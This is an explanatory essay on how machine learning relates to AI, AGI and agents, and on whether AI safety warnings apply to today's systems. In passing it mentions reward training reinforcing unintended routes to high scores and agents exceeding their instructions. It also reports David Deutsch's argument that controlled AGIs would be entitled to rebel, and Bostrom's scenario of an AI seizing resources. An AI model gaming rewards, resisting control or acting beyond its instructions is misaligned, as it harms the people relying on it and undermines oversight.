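# Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence: Where the Line Lies and What It Means for Safety Arguments

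## How learned systems differ from programmed ones

Machine learning produces a program by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit data or rewards, instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) is made this way, including spam filters, chatbots and software that writes other software. Some researchers warn that AI could come to act against the people who build it, and perhaps escape their control. People often reply that these warnings are about a different kind of system, because today's systems are only machine learning.

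The reply's first premise is that safety warnings concern systems with goals of their own. Its second is that today's systems are machine learning, and only carry out what their developers trained them for. The conclusion is that the warnings do not apply to today's systems. This follows if a system that only carries out its training has no goals of its own, which seems fair, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. Much depends on what "what their developers trained them for" means. It could mean the behaviour the developers hoped for, the behaviour in the examples they supplied, or the quantity that the training procedure raised or lowered, and these can differ.

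### Two ways to build a spam filter

*A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), describes building a spam filter both by writing rules and by having the filter learn from examples. The hand-written version took about six months. Each rule was about a line of code, and simply looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection while wrongly flagging 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), explains the problem more generally. Handwritten rules are fragile when the data change, and features of a text interact in ways that people find hard to anticipate ("love" is a good sign in a film review, unless "don't" comes before it). However, anyone can read such rules and see why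 a message was marked as spam.

For the learned version, Graham took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and a program counted how often each word occurred in each set. From these counts, the program calculated the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. It then judged each new message by combining the fifteen word probabilities furthest from one half. This filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail, but it was designed for Graham's own mail and tested only on that.

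One of the strongest signs of spam in the resulting list was "ff0000", the web code for bright red. It was as good an indicator as any pornographic term, though nobody had written a rule about red. The list also had weaknesses. One spam got through because it contained "perl" and "python", the names of programming languages, which in Graham's mail were signs that a message was legitimate.

### One update, with numbers

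Graham's filter learned by counting. Modern systems mostly learn by repeated correction. The program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and shifts its parameters a little to reduce the error. The simplest version is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin use to introduce the subject. Every word has a weight. To judge a message, the program multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive total gives one close to 1, and a large negative total gives one close to 0.

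Boyd-Graber, in *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, gives the correction rule:

new weight = old weight + step size × (right answer − predicted probability) × word count

Boyd-Graber's slides apply the rule to two tiny documents made of the letters A to D. In this version, words replace the letters, and the right answer is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. All weights start at zero and the step size is 1. The first message is spam and contains "click" four times, "offer" three times and "meeting" once. Because the weights are all zero, the program gives it a 0.5 probability of being spam, and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The weight of "click" rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2, that of "offer" by 1.5 and that of "meeting" by 0.5. "Lecture" does not occur in the message, so its weight stays at zero. The constant behaves like a word that occurs once in every message, so it rises by 0.5.

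After one update, "meeting" already counts as mild evidence of spam, only because it appeared in a spam message. The next message is legitimate and contains "offer" once, "meeting" three times and "lecture" four times. Its total is 3.5, which the formula converts to a 97% probability of spam. The correction is large because the prediction is badly wrong.

| Word | Count in the spam message | Weight afterwards | Count in the legitimate message | Weight afterwards |
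|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| offer | 3 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.53 |
| meeting | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | −2.41 |
| lecture | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | −3.88 |
| (constant) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.47 |

The developers chose the messages and their labels, the features to count (in this case, words), the formula that turns weights into a verdict, the measure of error and the correction rule. In this reference's terms, they chose the data, the architecture and the training objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers). The training procedure, not the developers, set the weight for "meeting" at −2.41, and different messages would have produced a different weight.

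This hardly matters in a filter with five weights, because anyone can print the weights and read them. It matters more in large systems. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, as a series of stacked logistic regression classifiers, with the outputs of one layer feeding the next. Its developers no longer pick the features either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training produces the features at every layer. In an image model, the early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and later layers detect faces or objects. The report also describes the inner workings of such models as poorly understood. So developers may be unable to state the rule their system follows, even when they can state the objective exactly.

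### What a test can promise

A filter that recognised only the 8,000 messages in its collection would be useless. It must generalise, which means working well on inputs outside the training data. Good results on the training data are weak evidence of this. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a sufficiently flexible model can fit any labels, even random ones, by memorising them. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples as a test set, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the test set.

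If the test examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, so that each kind of input keeps appearing with the same frequency, the error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the future error rate. The estimate gets more precise as the test set grows, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n) for n test examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that 2,500 examples reduce one standard deviation to one percentage point, and that 10,000 give about 95% confidence that the estimate is within one point of the true rate. A filter that misclassifies 2% of 10,000 fresh messages should therefore misclassify between 1% and 3% of later ones.

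This strong result is the best support for calling machine learning predictable. It holds even if nobody understands the learned rule, and it applies to a network with billions of parameters as well as to the five weights above. However, it requires a fresh test set. If developers try 20 models on the same test set, they may be unable to rule out that at least one score is a fluke. If they design the next model after looking at the scores, the test set is no longer a proper test of that model.

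The larger gap is in the condition about the source. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-domain. The guarantee does not cover out-of-domain inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. It also describes a real case, in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected it from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. It would have scored just as well on a test set from the same two groups, but that score would have been little evidence of how it would perform on real patients.

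Sometimes the inputs change because of the system. Spammers who find their messages blocked write new ones that look like nothing in the training data. If a lender learns to trust applicants in Oxford shoes, more applicants will soon wear them. Graham's remedy was to keep training the filter on whatever users delete as spam, so that it picks up new spellings of old words without anyone adding a rule. That helps, but some of the new spam has to get through before the filter can learn from it.

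Test results have two more limits, even in-domain. First, an error rate is an average, so it does not show which inputs will go wrong or how much harm a mistake will do; a lost newsletter and a lost job offer each count as one error. Second, a test score does not identify the rule the system learned. Two rules that agree on every in-domain input get the same score but may disagree everywhere else, which is how correct training data can sometimes teach the wrong rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts machine learning with control theory, the mathematics that lets engineers validate aircraft and show that their chance of failure is extremely low. According to CSET, modern machine learning methods offer no comparable safety guarantee, and many systems risk failing in unforeseen situations.

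### From next-word prediction to an agent

Developers train chatbots with the same kind of procedure as the spam filter, on a vastly larger scale. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the next word is a classification task, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. Nobody has to label the examples because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token (a word or a piece of one) serves as the right answer for the tokens before it, so any text supplies worked examples. In this stage, called pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which according to the *International AI Safety Report* takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

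The outcome is a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) adds that base models reproduce the patterns in their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse, because they were trained only to predict text. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good answers, changing only the data and keeping next-token prediction as the objective.

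The next stage of training uses rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these rankings until it can score new answers roughly as people would. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can often provide the reward instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* identifies reinforcement learning as the basis of today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

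Training with rewards gives developers less control over the result than training with examples. Instead of showing the model what a right answer looks like, developers only grade what it produces, so training reinforces any route to a high grade, including routes they never thought of. When the grade comes from a reward model, the objective is also partly learned and has blind spots that the developers did not choose. What a chatbot "was trained for" can then mean at least three things: continuing text, imitating good answers and scoring well. The same output usually satisfies all three, but when they conflict, the premise that the system only does what its developers trained it for does not settle which one prevails.

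An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, although laws and researchers draw the boundary in different places. Turning a language model into an agent requires little extra machinery. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A hand-written program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

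Memory in this design is mostly text. The program puts earlier messages and results back into the prompt each time, and when the text grows too long for the model to process, the program replaces it with a shorter version. The loop itself does not change the model's parameters.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which can also combine a language model with tools. In a workflow, hand-written code fixes the order of the steps and the model only carries them out. Workflows are more predictable, but agents are better suited to open-ended tasks whose steps nobody can specify in advance. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound from one step to the next. Developers can cap the number of steps or have the agent stop for human approval, but within those limits, the model's output determines what happens.

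Calling a system "only machine learning" therefore does not rule out agency. An agent of this kind is a learned predictor inside a programmed loop. It also fits the same-distribution condition less well than a spam filter does, because its actions supply part of its future input. A coding agent, for example, will later read the file it edited. How the system works does not settle whether it has goals of its own beyond the task the user gave it.

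### Who accepts which premise

People disagree about how to apply two premises, that warnings about AI concern systems with goals and that training does not give a system goals of its own. Some accept both and apply the warnings only to general AI, a system able to do most kinds of cognitive work a person can do, because they think present AI is obedient and general AI would not be. Others see AI as a tool that people control from outside, so they also accept both premises and extend the one about training to every future machine. People who think the risk comes from agents accept the premise about warnings, but accept the one about training only for systems that predict and do not act. A fourth group rejects the premise about training because they think training can give a system goals of its own. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes their view that machine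 learning will generally produce goals other than the ones developers trained for.

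## How definitions separate machine learning, general AI and agents

The labels "machine learning", "general AI" and "agent" describe different properties of a system, though people often treat them as levels on one scale with machine learning at the bottom. "Machine learning" describes the method that produced the system's behavior, in which training set its parameters rather than programmers writing its rules. "General AI" describes breadth, or how many kinds of task the system can do. "Agent" describes autonomy, which here means whether the system also acts or only returns answers. Someone who calls a system "just ML, not AI" could be making a distinction of method, breadth or autonomy, and an argument that works for one distinction may fail for another.

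### Two names with different jobs

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same. This goal sets a standard for behaviour but does not specify a method.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on a checkers program described a method, programming computers to learn from experience, which Samuel expected would eventually spare people much of the detailed programming. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gave the definition that students are still taught, which is that a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with experience. Graham's spam filter fits this definition. Its task is sorting mail, the measure is the share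 of messages it sorts correctly, and its experience is the labelled collection. Mitchell's definition doesn't limit how wide the class of tasks may be, and the tasks may involve acting, as in one of Mitchell's examples, a robot that learns to drive on highways.

AI originally named a goal, and machine learning named one way to pursue it. In 2018 the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan complained that most of what the public called AI was what researchers had called machine learning for decades. His complaint about the label was fair, since much of that software did nothing like human thinking, but it does not show that machine learning could never produce something that deserved to be called AI.

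### What counts as an AI system in law

Lawmakers need a definition of AI that leaves out ordinary software. Member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) approved their current one in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) explained it in a memorandum. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Such systems vary in their autonomy and how much they adapt after deployment.

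An earlier version called the objectives "human-defined", but the revision dropped those words. The OECD's *What is AI?* describes several ways a system can have an objective. A developer can write it into the system directly. It can be implicit in hand-written rules, as when a driving system has a rule to stop at red lights but no stated aim of avoiding accidents. It can also be implicit in training data, and the OECD accepts that the engineers may then not know what the objectives are. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a person who started its development. Both claims can be true, because people can start a process without knowing everything it will produce.

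The OECD definition covers both learned and hand-written systems. The OECD's example of a hand-written system is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which are only enough to play legal moves. Its good moves came largely from searching through possible continuations of the game. DeepMind's engineers also gave the rules to AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself.

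The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording in Article 3(1). In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated 29 July, the Commission splits the definition into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based. Quantum computers count, and so do biological systems that can compute.
2. It has some degree of autonomy. The bar is low: a system can qualify even if a person supplies every input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output.
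3. It may adapt after deployment. This element is optional, so a model whose parameters stay fixed after training still counts.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives. These can differ from its intended purpose. A company's assistant might have the objective of answering questions about documents accurately, while its purpose is to help a department with its work.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
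6. The outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The fifth element, inference, does the most to separate AI from other software. In the narrow sense, to infer is to derive an output from an input, which much ordinary software also does. The Commission reads the word more broadly, so that it also covers developers' use of AI techniques to derive a model from data or encoded knowledge when building the system. Machine learning is one family of such techniques, including supervised learning from labelled examples and reinforcement learning from rewards. The other family is logic- and knowledge-based, so a system can be AI in law without having learned anything from data. In early medical expert systems, for example, the builders encoded doctors' knowledge so that the program could draw conclusions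 from a patient's symptoms.

The Commission places four kinds of simple system outside the definition:

- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** These speed up or approximate well-established methods, and the Commission names linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. A learned model that approximates cloud physics to make a weather simulation run faster also falls outside.
- **Basic data processing.** Examples are a database that finds all customers who bought a certain product and a dashboard that charts sales.
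- **Classical heuristics.** The example is a chess program that uses minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, together with a hand-written way of scoring positions.
- **Simple prediction.** One example is a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Some of these systems do learn. The Commission accepts that simple predictors may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance. So the legal line runs roughly between sophisticated and simple systems, not between learned and hand-written ones, and it is blurry. The Commission itself uses a spam filter as an example of supervised learning, but the filter in the previous section used logistic regression, one of the methods named in the exclusions, so a lawyer could argue that case either way. Chess programs are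 also hard to classify. The Commission lists search methods among the knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, then excludes the minimax chess program, while the OECD treats Deep Blue, a program of that type, as an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

None of this changed when the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows Article 3(1) unchanged. Within Article 3, lawmakers changed only the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of smaller companies. They also provided for a list of administrative codes that classify AI systems partly by their underlying technology. The codes record which kinds of system each assessment body is competent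 to check.

Whether a system meets the legal definition is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act, because the duties depend on risk. The OECD notes that a simple system can still carry risk, though its safety may be easier to assure.

### How researchers define general AI

Neither legal definition depends on how many kinds of task a system can do (the AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter). The most useful starting point for separating general AI from narrower systems is the "Levels of AGI" framework. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Position* after comparing nine earlier definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some of the nine were much easier to meet than others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models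 of 2023 already were AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which makes autonomy part of the definition.

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on breadth and performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everybody. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better at a few. In September 2023 they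 rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, since these models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, as a Superhuman narrow system.

Two parts of their definition of AGI bear on the reply that today's systems are only machine learning. The definition rates a system by what it can do, not how it works, so a learned system and a hand-written one with the same abilities get the same rating. It also does not require autonomy. Greater ability makes more independent uses possible, but developers and users still choose how much independence to allow, and they may allow less than the system could handle.

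*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more exactly, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of ability tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

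Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. That fits the design described in the previous section, in which the parameters stay fixed during use. The equal weights are a choice, however, and they affect which systems count as AGI. A system that failed only the tests of hearing and sound would score 90% and fall short of AGI. Morris and colleagues, who expect the threshold to be very high but probably below 100%, might classify it as AGI.

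*Position* left the choice of tests open. A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to fill that gap by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. But lists of abilities can leave out agency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions based on human ability tests, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, exclude autonomous action without stating whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A system could therefore score 100% even if it acted only when prompted.

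The definition of AGI also affects how current systems are judged. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. In June 2026 they judged current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The physicist David Deutsch would reject all these scales because he considers general intelligence to be the ability to create new explanations, which no score on a list of tasks establishes.

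### Agents by degree

There is even less agreement about agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers have used the word in different ways since the 1970s and still have no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that a language model direct its own process and use of tools. A program that files expense claims in a fixed order of steps, with a language model filling in the forms, could be an agent under OpenAI's definition but would be a workflow under Anthropic's.

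Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
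- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. With a more agentic system, the person only names the topic, and the system finds the papers and compiles the review. The task is the same, but the system makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

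The "as if" in the third characteristic means that Chan and colleagues are describing behaviour, so a system can count as goal-directed whether or not anything inside it represents a goal. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it.

Chan and colleagues separate agency from autonomy, which in one common usage means operating for a long time without a human operator. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agents, because the robots can run this way but stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. The EU uses "autonomy" in an even weaker sense that includes spam filters. A person can therefore truthfully call a system autonomous in one sense and deny it in another, so people arguing about whether present AI is autonomous often need to agree first on which sense they mean.

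Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can affect its environment, with more weight for the physical world than for a simulation. The other two are the complexity of the goals it can pursue and its generality. They applied the scales to four systems:

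- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, got 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality, because everything it does happens on a Go board.
- Waymo's self-driving car got 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality.
- ChatGPT-3.5, without tools, got 3 for generality and 2 for both autonomy and efficacy.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools, also got 3 for generality, but 3 for autonomy and efficacy and 4 for goal complexity.

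The car has the highest ratings for autonomy and efficacy although it can only drive, so a system can be highly agentic without being general. The two language models have the same breadth, but the one with tools can do more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and environment. Giving a model access to a company's software can therefore make it more agentic without further training. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), this matters for safety because chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their outputs, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, such as by hacking a website.

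Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one dimension of agency. Treating generality and agency separately is better for judging the reply about machine learning, partly because some researchers propose to build very capable systems that do not act.

### Five systems on three lines

The table sorts five kinds of system by method, breadth and autonomy. A "broad" system handles many different kinds of cognitive task, but it need not meet any definition of AGI.

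| System | Method | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, such as a formula fitted to past sales to predict house prices | Learned | Narrow | Answers |
| Chess engine | Hand-written (Deep Blue) or largely learned (AlphaZero) | Narrow | Acts, but only within the game |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Learned | Narrow | Answers |
| Chatbot without tools | Learned | Broad | Answers |
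| Coding agent | Learned model in a hand-written loop | Broad | Acts: edits files and runs commands |

The learned systems alone cover every combination of breadth and autonomy. Linear regression and AlphaFold are narrow and only answer, while AlphaZero is narrow and acts. The chatbot is broad and only answers, while the coding agent is broad and acts. So no one can tell whether a system is broad, or whether it acts, just from knowing that it is machine learning.

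The EU's definition matches none of the three columns. It excludes a hand-written minimax chess program, but it may also exclude a simple regression, which is learned. AlphaZero has the same breadth and autonomy as the minimax program, but it learned from experience, which the Commission says classical heuristics don't do.

In a coding agent like Codex, the learned model chooses the steps, and the loop that programmers wrote around it only carries them out. The loop is therefore a weak reason to say that the agent is not purely machine learning. This arrangement can handle very large jobs. Genewein and colleagues cite the use of AI to port a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

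A better objection is that "broad" is too weak. People who say the warnings concern general AI usually mean something at or above the human level, and by the standard of Genewein et al., no system had reached that level by June 2026. That is reasonable, but it rests on what the systems can do, so it has to be checked again whenever they improve. The use of machine learning doesn't support the objection, because Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. both measure abilities regardless of how a system acquired them, and a system made entirely by machine learning could pass either test.

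If anything, the connection between method and breadth is the opposite of what the reply suggests. None of the hand-written systems in the table is broad. The only example of a general system without AI in Morris and colleagues' chart is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online service where human workers do the tasks.

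## The view that present AI is obedient and general intelligence would not be

The physicist David Deutsch thinks general AI would be nearly the opposite of today's systems, because programs so far do as they are told and a general intelligence would not. Many people who say that the warnings do not apply to current AI assume instead that general AI would be a more capable version of it. Calling software obedient sounds like an assurance that it is safe, so what Deutsch means by the word matters.

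### Deutsch's argument

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch starts from how people learn from one another. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling has to guess what each action is for. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner has to criticise and replace them. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, and he uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations this way. He excludes statistical updating because it can adjust or choose among existing guesses but cannot create a new one.

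Chess programs are Deutsch's main example of software that does not think. Any position has a finite tree of possible continuations, far too big to search completely, and the program has to find one that leads to checkmate, or at least a draw. According to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has come from restricting the search more tightly to branches likely to reach that goal. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program cannot consider these options, and Deutsch thinks this limitation is what enables it to play chess at all.

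Deutsch concludes that an AGI would have no "specifiable functionality", meaning no fixed test of what counts as a successful output for a given input. It would choose and revise its own aims. Elementary introductions to computing describe the computer as a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron, and he thinks the name fits every program to date. An AGI would be a DATA, a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application. He argues that developers therefore cannot reach one by adding more and more abilities. They will also have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how they make chatbots and coding agents now.

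### Rights instead of shackles

Deutsch is fairly relaxed about present AI. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, he compares its risks to those of any new technology. His example is the first public demonstration of a steam locomotive, which killed a member of parliament because people were not used to anything that fast. He wants close supervision of new AI systems and quick intervention when they make errors, but he does not expect an apocalypse.

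Deutsch thinks AGIs would be people, as dangerous as people can be but no more so. Humans could use the same faster hardware to speed up their own thinking, and because any universal computer can emulate any other, a human mind could have any idea an AGI could. He sees the danger in trying to control AGIs. If some were built to be unable to stop playing chess, they would be morally entitled to rebel, as slaves are, and sooner or later some would. He would give AGIs full human rights and a place in the culture, and courts could fine those that committed crimes. Talking to the podcaster Naval in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he added that an AGI that does not own the computer it runs on is a slave, and that voting rules would need changes in case one made a billion copies of itself.

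If he is right, work on controlling AGIs would help cause the rebellion it is meant to prevent. But his advice depends on knowing which side of the line a system is on, and he doesn't accept that personhood comes in degrees in any serious sense. Anyone who mistakes an AGI for a tool enslaves a person, while anyone who mistakes a tool for an AGI gives rights and property to a machine that, in his view, cannot make moral judgements.

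Deutsch writes that an AGI's choices will be hard to predict without running it, "like an AI's". People who call present AI obedient often call it predictable too, but he does not. The difference he sees is that nobody could prove from an AGI's starting state what it will never think. That difference separates an AGI from a chess engine, whose programmers can prove that it will only output legal moves. But nobody can give a comparable proof of what a large language model will never write, so in that respect a chatbot is closer to Deutsch's AGI than to his chess program.

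### Obeying the code, the objective or the user

A program can be obedient by executing its code, by pursuing the objective its developers set, or by doing what its user asks.

Barring hardware faults, every program follows its code, and an AGI would too. Deutsch accepts that we can assume, without loss of generality, that an AGI is a deterministic program. This kind of obedience therefore cannot distinguish AI from AGI. Nor does it show that a program is safe, because a program with a fatal bug also does what its code specifies.

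A chess engine is well described as obedient to an objective, because its programmers write the goal into it and it evaluates lines of play against that goal. Training a language model lowers its prediction error and then raises its reward, but the finished model calculates neither when it answers a question, and finding out what goals training leaves behind, if any, requires separate evidence. Even perfect obedience to an objective might not be reassuring. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI agent is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and, without ever rebelling against its task, converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Deutsch replies to such stories that forcing a mind into a "monomaniacal channel" makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen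 difficulties, so it would get stuck long before it reached the planets.

Users care most about whether a system does what they ask, and software can fail to do that while obeying its code. Deutsch gave Naval an example in *The Deutsch Files I* in January 2024. He had asked ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates sitting with the young Plato and other friends, and it put Socrates on a sort of throne. Deutsch then asked for Socrates to sit level with the others and for Plato, who was a wrestler, to be a bit taller. In the next picture Socrates was still taller than everyone else and Plato was shirtless, and three or four more prompts failed to restore the shirt.

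When the other interviewer, Brett Hall, joked that ChatGPT was disobedient, Deutsch replied, "If only." In his sense, a system disobeys only if it understands an order and refuses it. He had once ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and it tried to comply without grasping what he wanted.

This usage is consistent, but it makes the word much less reassuring. If every failure to follow an instruction counts as a misunderstanding, then present AI is obedient whatever it does. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files harms the company using it even if the agent did not understand what it was doing. Records of deployed agents exceeding their instructions do not refute Deutsch, but they are a good reason not to assume that AI he calls obedient is safe.

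### From chess to open-ended text

Deutsch's account of chess programs also fits one that learns, like AlphaZero. He allows for programs that learn to limit their own attention, and AlphaZero's goal was still to win. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him whether a similar system, a nearly blank network trained on financial history, could work out profitable trades by itself. Deutsch thought this possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas. He gave the smartphone as an example and said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

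The account fits chatbots less well. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that all the effort that ever made AIs more capable had gone into narrowing their range of potential "thoughts". Pre-training does narrow something, since the model learns to give implausible continuations a low probability. But developers made language models broad by training them on enormous and varied collections of text, including text in which people refuse orders, abandon games and invent new ones. A chess engine can only output a move, whereas a chatbot can output the rules of a new game or a reason for not playing. Whether there is any thinking behind the words is open to dispute, but nobody designed those options out. (Later training on human ratings does remove some of them, which is closer to what Deutsch describes.)

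Deutsch could reply that coping with something new takes no creativity. He says a wolf can chase a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never seen because its genes contain a vast amount of knowledge. A chatbot might likewise handle new requests with knowledge that people put into its training data. He told TNO that when programs find regularities in complex data, programmers have supplied the knowledge beforehand, "although perhaps not deliberately". Ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence about his view. Solving a famous problem that no human has solved would be much better evidence, because the solution could not already be in the data.

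### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Deutsch himself named such a problem. He told Naval that ChatGPT did arithmetic like a student who practises for tests without learning what multiplication is. He added, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", and predicted that they would not prove it or anything like it. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

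AI systems began to settle well-known problems within three years. Understanding AI lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, and 706 results that OpenAI released together in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reported that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the next day that it was correct. Like Deutsch, superforecasters had not expected this. They had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Riemann and Navier–Stokes, by the end of the year.

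According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach to the proof and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me". It supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. It is hard to credit him with ideas he could not yet fully explain, which weakens the possible defence that a person with a tool proved the theorem.

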